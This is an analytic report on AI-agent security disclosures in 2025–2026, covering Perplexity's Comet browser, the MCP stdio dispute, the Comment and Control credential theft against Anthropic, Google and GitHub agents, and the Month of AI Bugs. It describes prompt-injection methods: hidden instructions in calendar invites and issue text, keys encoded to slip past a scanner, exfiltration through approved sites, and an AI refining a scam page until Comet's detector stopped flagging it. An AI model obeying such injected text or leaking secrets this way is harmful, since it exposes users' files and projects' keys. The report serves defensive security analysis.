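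The press release used stronger language than the demonstration. TechIntelPro's *Obscure MCP API in Comet Browser Breaches User Trust* quotes the release as saying that "the question is not if but when Perplexity will be compromised". The same passage includes an acknowledgement that there was no evidence of Perplexity misusing the interface.

Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, called the report "entirely false" in a written reply quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. He added that SquareX had presented false research once before. SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* quotes the company describing the scenario as "contrived". The two sides disagreed on four main points:

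| Point | SquareX | Perplexity | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interface | It was hidden and could run any command | It is how Comet runs local tools | Anyone with an older copy of Comet could look for it |
| Consent | No request for permission appeared | Users approve each tool and further commands | Anyone could repeat the demonstration until the update |
| The demonstration | It showed what the interface allowed | A person had to load the malware | The manual steps are visible in the video |
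| Private notice | It reported the flaw on 4 November and got no reply | It received a link it could not open, and its requests for access went unanswered | Nothing, without the messages |

SiliconANGLE (2025) gave a third account of the contact between the two companies, writing that SquareX had approached Perplexity before publication and that Perplexity had declined to comment.

After the report came out, Perplexity updated Comet without an announcement, and the same demonstration then produced the message "Local MCP is not enabled". Perplexity told Help Net Security that it had made the change out of an "abundance of caution". According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, the company also explained that publicity would encourage people to try attacks of their own, and that if even one succeeded, "we’ve still failed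 our users".

### Three questions in one quarrel

Much of the dispute came from treating three questions as one: whether the behaviour existed, how hard it was to abuse, and who was responsible for preventing abuse. Perplexity answered a claim about what Comet could do by pointing out how much work the demonstration took. SquareX had good evidence that the interface existed, but wrote as though that evidence also showed an attack was coming.

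The interface did exist, since Perplexity explained its purpose and switched it off. It is harder to judge whether users had to consent, though the two accounts may be compatible. Perplexity described what happens when a user sets up a local tool in the normal way. SquareX said its researchers had not installed any such tool and that the attack worked on every Mac and Windows copy of Comet without extra configuration. A permission request during normal setup would not help if an attacker could bypass it. SquareX said three outside researchers had reproduced the attack, but TechRadar did not name them, and after the update nobody could repeat the test on a current copy.

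Perplexity was right about how difficult the demonstrated attack would be. An attacker who can persuade someone to enable developer mode and load a malicious extension could probably persuade them to run malware directly, so the interface would give the attacker little extra. Nishant Sharma, SquareX's head of research, told Help Net Security that the company chose this method because it did not involve compromising Perplexity, and that real attackers would more likely exploit a flaw in the website or the connection. That is a reasonable excuse, since breaking into Perplexity's site could have been illegal. But it also means that nobody demonstrated the more dangerous attack, and outsiders do not know whether Perplexity's site had a flaw that would have allowed it.

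Responsibility depends on the attack. Users who load an unknown extension by hand bear some responsibility for the result, but they can do nothing about a flaw in Perplexity's website. Perplexity replied that every technology company runs the risk of attackers tricking an employee. It has a point, because anyone who took over a browser maker's automatic update system could send malware to its users. But companies guard update systems closely, while flaws in ordinary web pages are common. Perplexity let its web pages reach an interface that could run commands, which made a website bug potentially as serious as a compromised update. Only Perplexity could change that, and it did within about a day of the report. SquareX's central complaint was therefore sound, although its ransomware video and its prediction about Perplexity made the danger seem more immediate than the evidence showed.

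### The named disclosures of 2026

Zenity, which sells a platform for monitoring and controlling AI agents, announced a group of flaws called PleaseFix on 3 March 2026 and named the ones in Comet PerplexedBrowser. In one attack, the attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions far below the visible text. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, Comet followed the instructions, searched the computer for a file containing passwords and sent its contents to the attacker. A second attack used Comet's access to the password manager 1Password. Zenity called the file attack zero-click, but as with EchoLeak, the user had to ask the assistant for something first.

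Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* gives an unusually complete timeline. Zenity reported the file attack on 22 October 2025. A month later Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, raised the report to the top priority level, and Perplexity acknowledged it on 4 December. The first fix came on 23 January. Zenity found a way around it within four days and extended its deadline from 90 to 120 days. It confirmed the second fix on 13 February and published 18 days later. Brave's case also involved a partial fix, a retest and a second fix, but Brave published less than a month after reporting the problem, while Zenity waited more than four months.

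The final fix prevents Comet's agent from opening local files, regardless of any instructions in a page or prompt, but users can still open them. Zenity praised Perplexity for putting this rule in the browser's code instead of relying on the language model to recognise an attack.

"This is not a bug," said Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, who had demonstrated an attack on Copilot in 2024, in the press release from Zenity (2026). "It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." This view suits a company that sells continuous monitoring, because customers need less help with a bug once it is fixed. But he was right about the cause. Perplexity had itself called prompt injection an unsolved problem in October, and CyberScoop noted OpenAI's view that such flaws are "unlikely to ever" be fully solved in browser agents. Perplexity's rule removed one of the worst things Comet could do after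 obeying hostile instructions, though it did not make the agent any better at recognising them.

1Password said the root cause was in Comet, not in its own product. Users had to change settings themselves to get some of the remaining protection, according to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*.

In early 2026 Guardio introduced a second name, "AgenticBlabbering". The report with that title describes how the company intercepted traffic between Comet and Perplexity's servers, including Comet's reasons for finding a page suspicious. Guardio gave those reasons to another AI system, which rewrote a fake pet shop site until Comet stopped flagging it, after four attempts and less than four minutes. Guardio concluded that a scam refined this way would work on everyone using the same agent, but it described only one run, and in its own tests the previous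 summer Comet had behaved differently from one run to the next.

The same post mentions in one sentence that Comet's screenshots, which could show inboxes or invoices, were on a public server where anyone with the full link could open them without logging in. Guardio didn't give this problem a name. It was an ordinary privacy problem that needed no clever AI to exploit, though an attacker would have needed the link.

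### What the finders recommended

Brave proposed that browser makers separate the user's instructions from the text of web pages, ask the user before sensitive actions and keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing. Brave had no product to sell Perplexity for this purpose, but it could advertise the same features in its own browser. Perplexity later took a similar approach. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes controls over logins and purchases and a visible record of the agent's reasoning. That record is in some tension with Guardio's advice that agents should reveal less about why they stop.

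SquareX asked Perplexity to disable the interface, tell users about it and let them opt out, none of which required buying anything. But SquareX's web page advertised the company's extension alongside the findings. SquareX says the extension detects malicious extensions. The attack in the video used a malicious extension, but Sharma considered another method most likely.

The other vendors' advice more closely matched their own products. Guardio, whose business is detecting scams, wanted agents to have phishing detection, checks on web addresses and scanning for malicious files. LayerX, which had already offered security managers its extension for Comet, told them to evaluate tools that "detect and neutralize malicious AI prompts". Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* recommended permission controls and visibility into what agents do, both of which Zenity sells. Such tools may help a company whose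 employees already use these browsers, but Perplexity made the repairs to Comet's command interface and file access, and those protected people who had not bought any of these tools.

Two of the companies that had reported flaws in Comet were soon bought. Zscaler (2026), a cloud security company, announced its purchase of SquareX on 5 February, eleven weeks after the dispute began. Akamai, which had lost the bidding for Aim, agreed in May to buy LayerX for about $205 million and completed the deal on 2 July, according to Akamai (2026). Both buyers wanted a way to add security to browsers that customers already used. SquareX and LayerX already sold such products before they published anything about Comet's flaws.

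## The Model Context Protocol dispute, 2026: flaw or intended behaviour

SquareX objected to the way one browser used the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In April 2026 another security vendor, OX Security, objected to the protocol itself. OX sells tools that check code for weaknesses. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, it announced a "critical, systemic vulnerability" at the core of MCP. Anthropic, which created the protocol, had already told OX that the behaviour was expected. The two companies agree about what the software does but disagree about whether that behaviour is a flaw and who should prevent the harm.

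### How a configuration entry starts a program

Suppose a programmer wants an AI assistant to answer questions about a database on her laptop. She installs a small program that can query the database, then names that program in the assistant's configuration file. The assistant starts the program and exchanges text with it over standard input and output (stdio), a basic channel between programs. In MCP, the small program is called a "server", although it runs on her laptop and nobody else can reach it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP was originally designed for this arrangement. MCP can also connect to tools over the internet, in which case nothing has to start on the laptop.

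The local mode is harmless as long as the programmer chooses a program she trusts. But the entry can name any program, including one that deletes her files or gives a stranger control of the machine. MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers build on, start whatever program the entry names and only then check whether it supports MCP. If it doesn't, the user gets an error message, but the program has already run. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, calls this "Execute First, Validate Never". But the SDKs can't test for MCP support without starting the program, so an earlier check would have to use something else, such as a list of approved programs.

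The danger therefore depends on who can write the entry. OX Security found several products in which an outsider could:

- LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, let visitors to its web page add an entry without logging in. IBM's tool is meant for local use, but OX found 915 copies that anyone on the internet could reach.
- Letta, a hosted platform for agents, offered only internet connections on its web page, but its servers still accepted the local kind if a logged-in user altered the request. OX ran commands on Letta's own servers this way.
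- Flowise, another tool for building AI workflows, allowed only certain commands. One of these can itself run other programs, so OX got past the restriction in a single step.
- Windsurf, a programming tool with a built-in agent, wrote the entry itself after an indirect prompt injection from a web page.

In *MCP STDIO Command Injection*, the security vendor Archestra says the common cause is the assumption of a single, trusted caller, which fails once several people share a server. Penligent, another vendor, considers some local servers reasonable as long as nobody untrusted can influence which program runs.

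OX also submitted a harmless test server to 11 online directories where developers look for MCP servers, and nine of them published it. GitHub rejected it and Cline did not respond, as bdtechtalks reported in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The nine listings show a real weakness in the directories, but it has little to do with how MCP starts programs, because a malicious program can harm whoever installs it however it starts.

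### From January to April

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin's reading of the full report, Anthropic replied that this was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that it considered the design "a secure default". Soon afterwards, Anthropic added a warning to its security documentation that developers should use stdio adapters "with caution", but it did not change the code.

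OX says it repeatedly recommended a fix, then told Anthropic it intended to publish, and that Anthropic did not object. It published on 15 April, 98 days after first contacting Anthropic. That is slightly more notice than Project Zero gives, and Project Zero would not have waited once a company had declined to fix something. Meanwhile, OX had sent more than 30 private reports to other projects. LangFlow's maintainers received theirs on 11 January and acknowledged it on 18 March, after OX had tried several ways of reaching them.

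The report came out a week after Anthropic presented a new model, Claude Mythos, as a way to secure the world's software. OX used the announcement to call on Anthropic to "apply that same commitment closer to home". The coincidence helped the story, although a report sent in early January would have been due for publication around then anyway.

Most accounts of Anthropic's position come from OX or from reporters who had read its report. VentureBeat, which published *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* on 1 May, found no public statement by the company and got no reply from it. The closest thing to a first-hand answer is the Model Context Protocol project's security policy. That policy is not strictly Anthropic's, because the company had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX got in touch. OX and most of the press still called the protocol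 Anthropic's, and Anthropic did respond to OX's report.

Under the policy, the SDK does not protect the application and the local server from each other. A malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and the stdio mode "is not a sandbox", so it does not limit what a program can reach. This rule is sensible for the programmer with the database but less helpful for LangFlow, where a stranger picks the program. The project still accepts reports of injection bugs in the SDKs and of stdio code that an attacker can reach through a remote connection.

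MCP's maintainers had recognised the danger well before OX wrote to them. In July 2025, Delimarsky (2025) warned in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* of "silent command execution" through crafted configurations. The resulting rule, now final, requires applications that install local servers with one click to show the user the exact command and wait for approval. That would protect someone tricked into clicking an attacker's link, but not LangFlow, where the attacker would be the one approving the command.

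### Who else said "by design"

Several other companies gave OX similar answers. LangChain, maker of a popular library for building agents, said that checking untrusted input was the application author's responsibility. FastMCP's maintainers, who develop a library for writing MCP servers, said that starting a program was "by design, per the MCP specification". The developers of Cursor, a programming tool, replied that the user must click to accept a change to the configuration file. Google called the behaviour of its Gemini command-line tool a known issue, with no CVE and no fix planned soon. The *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also lists Amazon, NVIDIA and GitHub Copilot among the projects that treated OX's findings as expected behaviour.

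flyingpenguin took this agreement as a sign that nobody had thought very hard about the problem. But the answers differ more than that suggests, and Google's comes close to admitting a fault. FastMCP's is not independent of Anthropic's either, because it relies on Anthropic's specification. Each answer is defensible when read alone. Read together, they pass the job from the protocol to the library, from the library to the application, and from the application to a user who may click "accept" without knowing what the entry does.

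Under CERT/CC's test, a behaviour is a vulnerability if it violates a security policy. MCP's written policy allows an application to start the program that its configuration names, so the stdio mode is not a vulnerability. No reasonable policy for LangFlow would allow strangers to run programs on the machine that hosts it, so LangFlow did have a vulnerability. So Anthropic could be right about the protocol even though OX was right about a dozen products built on it.

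### Would a safer default have helped?

OX's best argument is that a change to the SDKs would reach every project that uses them, while a private report reaches only one. Developers had repeatedly made the same mistake. Besides its own findings, OX lists five earlier CVEs that other researchers had obtained for the same basic problem in separate products. Many people who build on MCP are not security specialists, and the SDK did not warn them that they were doing something dangerous. Flowise's developers knew of the risk and tried to filter the input, but their filter failed.

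Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, made the fullest case against OX. Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the rival vendor ARMO, granted that OX's research was real but objected that programmers' tools have run commands from configuration files for years. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, does this, as do the package manager npm, the editor VS Code and the Jupyter notebooks that data scientists use. He ranked the tools by how firmly they ask for permission and put MCP in the middle, because Claude Desktop and Cursor require approval for each server. He put features of Docker and of VS Code's development containers at the bottom, because they run a command without asking. "The naming is a marketing choice," he wrote, arguing that a flaw in Jupyter would not have made headlines.

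Some of his examples weaken his case. North Korean hackers have used VS Code's automatic tasks to take over the computers of people attending fake job interviews, and in late 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through the installation scripts of more than 795 npm packages. These attacks show that OX could have chosen many other targets, but they also show that attackers exploit this kind of convenience. Anthropic's engineers, who designed MCP in 2024, could have learned from the older tools.

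Hirschberg did point out that AI undermines the assumption behind the older tools that a person has looked at the configuration file before the computer acts on it. An agent that has read a hostile web page can write the file itself, as Windsurf did. He concluded that all such files need stronger protection and recommended monitoring which programs start on a machine, the sort of monitoring his company sells.

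OX proposed several remedies, and whether it was right depends on which one is considered. It claimed that one change to the protocol would instantly protect every downstream project.

A list of permitted commands is the weakest of the proposals. Flowise had such a list, and OX bypassed it because some of the permitted commands are designed to run other software. This is OX's most persuasive evidence against filtering by individual developers, but it is also evidence against an official list. Many MCP servers start with those same commands, so an official list would have to either include them and fail as Flowise's did, or leave them out and break the servers.

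OX also suggested that applications start only servers on a list fixed in advance. This would have stopped the attack on LangFlow. It would help less with Windsurf, unless the list were stored where the agent could not edit it.

The most practical suggestion was a setting that developers must switch on before their software can start arbitrary programs. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that the setting's name should make the danger clear. Developers who want users to add their own servers would still have to switch it on and check what those users enter. But nobody could switch it on by accident, and a reviewer could find every use of it with a simple search. The main drawback is that some existing applications would stop working until their developers changed them. That justifies phasing the setting in slowly, but not leaving developers with only a line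 in the documentation. OX still oversold the setting, because it would protect only projects that installed the new SDK.

### Which products got fixes

MCP itself has no CVE from this episode, so a company's scanners cannot flag it by number. The products built on it do. OX's first table covered ten, and by its own account only three had patches:

| Outcome in OX's advisories | Products |
|---|---|
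| CVE and a patch | LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT |
| CVE and a warning to users | Upsonic |
| CVE, reported but no patch listed | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Windsurf |
| CVE listed only in the fuller advisory | Flowise, LangBot |
| No CVE, fixed on the company's own servers | Letta |
| No CVE, all versions affected | LangFlow |

OX withheld the names of three more products. The first table listed the same CVE number for Bisheng and Jaaz, a mistake that the fuller advisory corrects.

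LangFlow had no CVE, even though it was one of the easiest products to attack because the attacker did not need an account. The flaws also varied in seriousness more than the label "critical" suggests. An attacker had to be logged in to exploit LiteLLM, while Bisheng let anyone register.

### What 150 million downloads counts

OX opened its advisory with figures of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. According to the OX Security page that offers the full report, the downloads were of MCP's SDKs in four programming languages. flyingpenguin's breakdown of the report instead lists 73 million for MCP's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. By that count, more than half of what OX elsewhere called "Anthropic downloads" were of other developers' software.

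The download total also doesn't measure exposure. It goes up whenever a computer fetches a copy, and automated systems that build and test software may fetch a new one many times a day. Installing FastMCP installs the Python SDK too, so one installation can count twice. LiteLLM is mainly used to let applications call models from different companies, and many people who download it may never use its MCP features. The total can also understate exposure, because a single download may end up in a service with thousands of customers.

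Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the SDKs had passed 400 million downloads a month by July, a fourfold increase that year. At that rate, they would reach OX's figure of 150 million in about eleven days. Anthropic used its figure as a sign of success, but downloads are a poor measure of how many users are satisfied or, in OX's case, endangered.

Even people who use MCP may not have the problem. OX wrote that any developer building on MCP "unknowingly inherits this exposure". Abderrahmane Smimite, who works on the compliance software CISO Assistant, tested that claim on his product's MCP server. He explains in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the attack could not apply, because the server never starts another program and has no field where an attacker could name one. The flaw was in applications that start MCP servers based on untrusted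 configuration. Smimite has an interest in reassuring his users, but the distinction is correct, and a great many downloads should therefore not count toward the total.

The estimate of 200,000 servers has a different weakness. It is about 27 times the 7,374 that OX found through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. flyingpenguin described those 7,374 as confirmed vulnerable, but OX called them "publicly accessible" in its advisory, which is a weaker claim. Company networks may contain many more copies that Shodan cannot detect, but an outsider could not reach most of those directly.

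OX was careful with this number in its advisory but not in its marketing. The advisory gives "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances", and its FAQ gives "7,000+ exposed servers". A later cheat sheet, OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, gives "200K+ exposed servers", turning the advisory's maximum into a minimum. The same sheet gives the number of downloads as "50M+" in one place and "150M+" in another.

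OX also used "zero-click" loosely. The advisory applies the term to both Windsurf and Cursor, then names Windsurf as the only programming tool that could be attacked without any action from the user. But in OX's technical account of the Windsurf attack, the victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt from it.

The cheat sheet was part of a larger campaign. A banner on the advisory page advertised a webinar called "Lessons for Security Leaders From Anthropic's MCP Failure". Further down, OX announced that its products could now find risky MCP configurations in customers' code and block them in code written by AI. OX also published a second cheat sheet, *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, for security leaders. Anthropic's refusal left every company to search its own code for the mistake, and OX sold products that did this. But OX had also pressed for a change at the source, which would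 have left its customers with less to look for. Much of its advice was free to follow, such as keeping these tools off the public internet and running them in a sandbox.

### How the claims spread

The Hacker News (2026) repeated OX's description of a "by design" weakness that could cascade through the AI supply chain, and quoted OX's claim about access to databases and chat histories. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* carried the same message to another large trade audience. Both put "by design" in quotation marks and used it to name the flaw, although companies use the phrase to say there is no flaw.

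News outlets reported the estimate of 200,000 servers differently. Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* attributed the claim to researchers in its headline and kept "up to" in its opening sentence. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* also attributed the warning to the researchers. Tom's Hardware wrote "up to 200,000" in the text of *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* but left out "up to" in the headline. bdtechtalks, which had interviewed Bustan, wrote that "more than 200,000 public servers" were potentially exposed, which presented the upper limit as a minimum and applied an estimate of all copies to public servers alone.

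News coverage changed other details too. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) reported that OX had been raising the issue with Anthropic since November 2025, when OX had only begun its research. This made Anthropic appear to have ignored the warning for two months longer. VentureBeat's headline attributed the flaw to 200,000 "MCP servers", but most of the products OX attacked were applications that start such servers.

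The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, then cited The Hacker News in AI-assisted notes on the subject. The Hacker News had taken its account from OX, so its article could not serve as an independent check. A security manager who saw the claim on OX's site, in the news and in the association's notes might still reasonably have thought that three organisations had confirmed it. AI assistance makes such notes quick to produce, so a claim can appear in more places without any new evidence for it. If an article leaves out a qualification from the original claim, such as "up to", a faithful AI-assisted summary of the article will leave it out too.

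The closest scrutiny came from people who build or sell related software. Hirschberg published within a week of OX, and Smimite before the end of April. flyingpenguin's author accepted OX's conclusions but set out the breakdown of the downloads, which made it possible to question them. He then recommended his own product, an agent gateway called Wirken. All of them had something to promote, but they also knew how to read the code, which few reporters do.

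### The protocol after July 2026

The project released a new version of the specification on 28 July. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the parts being phased out, which include three features and an older way of connecting over the internet, but not the stdio mode. Anthropic's announcement mentions stronger authorization, which concerns who may use a tool, not OX's complaint about which program a computer may start.

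The security policy published that month still leaves isolation to whoever runs the local server, but the project's Security Interest Group lists the isolation of stdio processes as a matter for the working group on connections. Isolation would limit the damage a hostile program could do once it started. Developers who let other people add MCP servers would still have to check which programs those people ask for.

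## Comment and Control, 2026: three paid reports and no public advisories

On 15 April 2026, the day OX Security published its complaint about MCP, the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed a way to steal secret keys from software projects through their AI agents. It worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. He named it Comment and Control, a pun on "command and control", the channel hackers use to direct machines they have taken over. All three companies had paid for his reports, but none had assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

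Guan is a senior cloud security engineer at Wyze Labs, which makes home cameras, and was not selling protection for coding agents. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him test the Google and GitHub agents.

### How a comment can reveal a key

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. On most public projects, a stranger can open an "issue" to report a problem or a "pull request" to propose a change to the code. GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, can automatically start an AI agent to answer the issue or review the change.

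The agent runs on a computer that holds some of the project's secret keys, including one for paid access to the AI model and another that lets the agent post comments or change code on GitHub. The agent also reads titles and comments that strangers can write. If one of these includes instructions to look up the keys and put them in the reply, the agent may post them where the stranger can see them.

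*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes an attack first on Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed changes for security flaws. Guan put his instructions in the title of a pull request, and the agent published the keys as a "security finding". *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), an exclusive for The Register, reports that an attacker could then change the title back to something ordinary and delete the agent's comment. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which answers issues, posted its own key in a public comment after the researchers added text that imitated a trusted part of its instructions.

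GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack. Somebody on the project had to assign the issue to it, and GitHub had added three further protections. Guan put his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub's page does not display, so the person assigning it would see only a harmless request. He then got past each protection:

- GitHub removed keys from the environment in which the agent ran commands, but other programs on the same machine still had them.
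- A scanner searched the agent's work for anything that looked like a key, but a simple encoding disguised the keys.
- A firewall blocked unapproved websites, but GitHub itself was an approved site, and the agent put the keys in a proposed change there.

Aim and Varonis had used approved sites in much the same way to get data out of Microsoft's Copilot.

Guan argues that Comment and Control differs from classic indirect prompt injection because the attacker does not have to wait for a victim to ask the agent for something. Unlike an EchoLeak attacker, someone attacking the Anthropic or Google tool could choose when the attack ran. That is a practical advantage, but the underlying weakness is the same.

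The number of exposed projects is unclear. By default, GitHub withholds secret keys from automation started by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the project. Guan acknowledges this and says some projects override the default, but he gives no count. The default would not have helped against the Google attack, which used an issue rather than a pull request. Neither Lyons nor SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* mentioned the default, so their readers could easily have overestimated how many projects were at risk from the attack on Anthropic's tool.

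### What the companies paid and changed

| Product | Bounty | Known changes | Reply on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | The tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt | None |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | $500 | None specified | A "previously identified architectural limitation" |

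Guan reported the first flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Lyons writes that Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal keys, and Guan showed that it could. In November the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, which is rated critical, and paid him $100. Google paid $1,337.

GitHub at first closed the Copilot report, calling the behaviour a known issue without significant security risk. It also said that its staff could not reproduce the behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a known issue. Guan reverse-engineered Copilot's code and showed that it contained a filter meant to prevent this exposure. GitHub then reopened the report and paid in March 2026, adding that the report had "sparked some great internal discussions".

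Anthropic's documentation now says to run the tool only on trusted pull requests, and recommends that a project member approve each outside contributor's request before the automation starts. Such approval would stop the attack if the member noticed the strange title. But changes from strangers most need a security review. As in the MCP dispute, Anthropic left the job of keeping hostile input away from the software to whoever sets it up.

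The fixes were also narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that his attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different wording, though he had not attempted a full bypass. Google gave its agent new instructions but left it with the same tools.

None of the companies answered Lyons, and none has publicly explained why it assigned no CVE. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* suggested that the industry has no established way to disclose such flaws, because they come from a model's behaviour and the available fixes are partial. But Microsoft had assigned a CVE to EchoLeak, another prompt injection, ten months earlier.

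### What users lose without a CVE

A vulnerability scanner compares the software an organisation uses with public lists of known flaws. If a flaw is not listed, the scanner does not report it, and the security team has no record to follow up. This matters most for projects that "pin" a tool to one exact version. Pinning is a common precaution against malicious updates, but it also blocks fixes until somebody changes the version by hand. Guan told Lyons he knew some users were on a vulnerable version and "may never know" it.

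The case for a CVE is weaker for Copilot Agent, because it runs on GitHub's own infrastructure and users have no version to update. GitHub could still have used an advisory to tell project owners to look for hidden text in issues they had already assigned to Copilot and to replace any keys that might have leaked.

A CVE would not have solved the problem either. A scanner would have prompted users of Anthropic's tool to install the version that blocked one command, but Guan points out that another command reaches the same information. Users could have updated, cleared the warning and remained exposed. Anthropic's advice to review only trusted pull requests was more useful than its patch, but people who had already installed the tool had little reason to reread the documentation.

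The Next Web went beyond the evidence when it wrote that vulnerabilities of this sort were "already being exploited in the wild". It named no project that had lost keys to any of Guan's three attacks, and no one has reported their use outside demonstrations.

### Related flaws that did get CVEs

Nine days after Guan's disclosure, Google published the kind of advisory Guan had wanted, but it covered two other flaws in Gemini CLI, the program behind Google's GitHub tool. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces the text. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it loaded settings from whatever folder it was examining, even if a stranger had supplied the contents. In one mode it also ignored the user's limits on which commands it could run. Google told everyone using the GitHub tool to review their setup and encouraged those who had pinned an older version to upgrade.

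The advisory thanks Elad Meged of the security vendor Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of another vendor, Pillar Security. Guan's publicity may have hurried Google, but the advisory contains no evidence of that. The change risked breaking customers' automation, so it probably took longer than nine days to prepare.

The Hacker News (2026) reported at the end of April that the flaw had the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 but no CVE identifier. MITRE's CVE entry, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), shows that Google assigned one on 24 June. Five days later, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) issued a warning about the flaw, more than two months after the fix came out. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also lists the flaw in *CVE-2026-12537* (2026). The delay suggests that much of the warning system depends on the CVE list, even when a public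 advisory already exists.

By 15 November nobody was known to have exploited the flaw, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at 0.2%. Only 11% of listed flaws had a lower chance, even though this one had the maximum severity score.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also got a CVE in June. The agent could open any page on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, without asking permission, even if the user had restricted its tools. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that an attacker who had slipped instructions to the agent could make it request particular files from the attacker's own collection. Hugging Face counts those requests as downloads, and the attacker could work out the stolen data from the counts. The official severity score is 6.0, or medium. The security vendor Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists 9.1 under an older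 version of the scale and credits Novee with reporting the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) is the flaw's entry in the database behind GitLab's scanner. GitHub assigned the CVE number for Claude Code but had issued none for its own Copilot Agent.

Meged presented these findings in August at Black Hat, a large security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged had tested each company's agent on the company's own project with the default settings, which answered the defence that users had set up their tools badly. Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub tool, the second and third each after Anthropic had fixed the one before. In OpenAI's Codex, an attacker could use one stage of the work to leave instructions that a later stage with more powers would trust, and OpenAI responded by isolating the stages.

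Novee promoted its research as vendors usually do. *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat* (Mitchell, 2026) previewed Novee's four sessions a week in advance and named the three famous companies. But the two CVEs had been public for about six weeks by then, so defenders could act on them before the talk.

The companies may have treated these flaws differently because the flaws looked more like conventional bugs. Gemini CLI and Claude Code had failed to enforce their own limits on what the agent could do, which counts as a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition. In Guan's attacks on the Anthropic and Google tools, the agents misused powers they were supposed to have. This does not explain the Copilot Agent case, since Guan had shown that GitHub's filter failed. GitHub may have considered a CVE unnecessary because it ran the service itself.

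### The Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, who reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot a year before Aim did, had already tried publicising agent flaws on a larger scale. Throughout August 2025 he published a series of posts, mostly about coding agents, on his site Embrace The Red. Dunateo (2025), in *CyberNews*, counted 29 vulnerabilities. The series covered at least 11 products. Its *Wrap Up* lists ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Amp, Devin and an Anthropic program that gives agents access to files, and Dunateo adds GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Amazon Q Developer, Google's Jules and Windsurf. At least two of the flaws, in GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, had CVEs.

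The introduction, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), says companies had fixed "many" of the flaws but gives no number. When companies were unresponsive, Rehberger published the unfixed flaws "to encourage accountability and timely action". He also argued that companies needed to assess and fix flaws faster because attackers would be using AI. Project Zero shortened its deadline for similar reasons fifteen months later.

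Publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers, but users of coding agents can often protect themselves without waiting for the manufacturer. They can remove the agent's access to keys or stop it from running commands without permission. Users who have not heard about the flaw have no reason to do either. Publication is still risky, because many users would never see Rehberger's posts and an interested attacker might.

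Rehberger knew how to attract readers. He gave the series a name, made videos, and called a hijacked agent a "ZombAI". In the title of one post, he said he had spent $500 testing Devin "So That You Don't Have To". GitHub later paid the same amount for the report of the attack on Copilot Agent. Putting so many companies' products under one title also made their shared weakness easier to see than a separate brand for each flaw would have.

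### Publicity without a product to sell

Guan used several of the same methods as vendors. He chose a catchy name and gave The Register an interview before publication, much as Aim had given its story to Fortune. He told Lyons that the three companies were "the top three", so he also preferred famous targets. He claimed to have made "the first public cross-vendor demonstration" of a single prompt injection pattern. That claim is open to dispute, because the vendor Aikido described the same pattern in tools from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI under its own brand, PromptPwnd. Aikido more cautiously called its work "one of the first verified instances".

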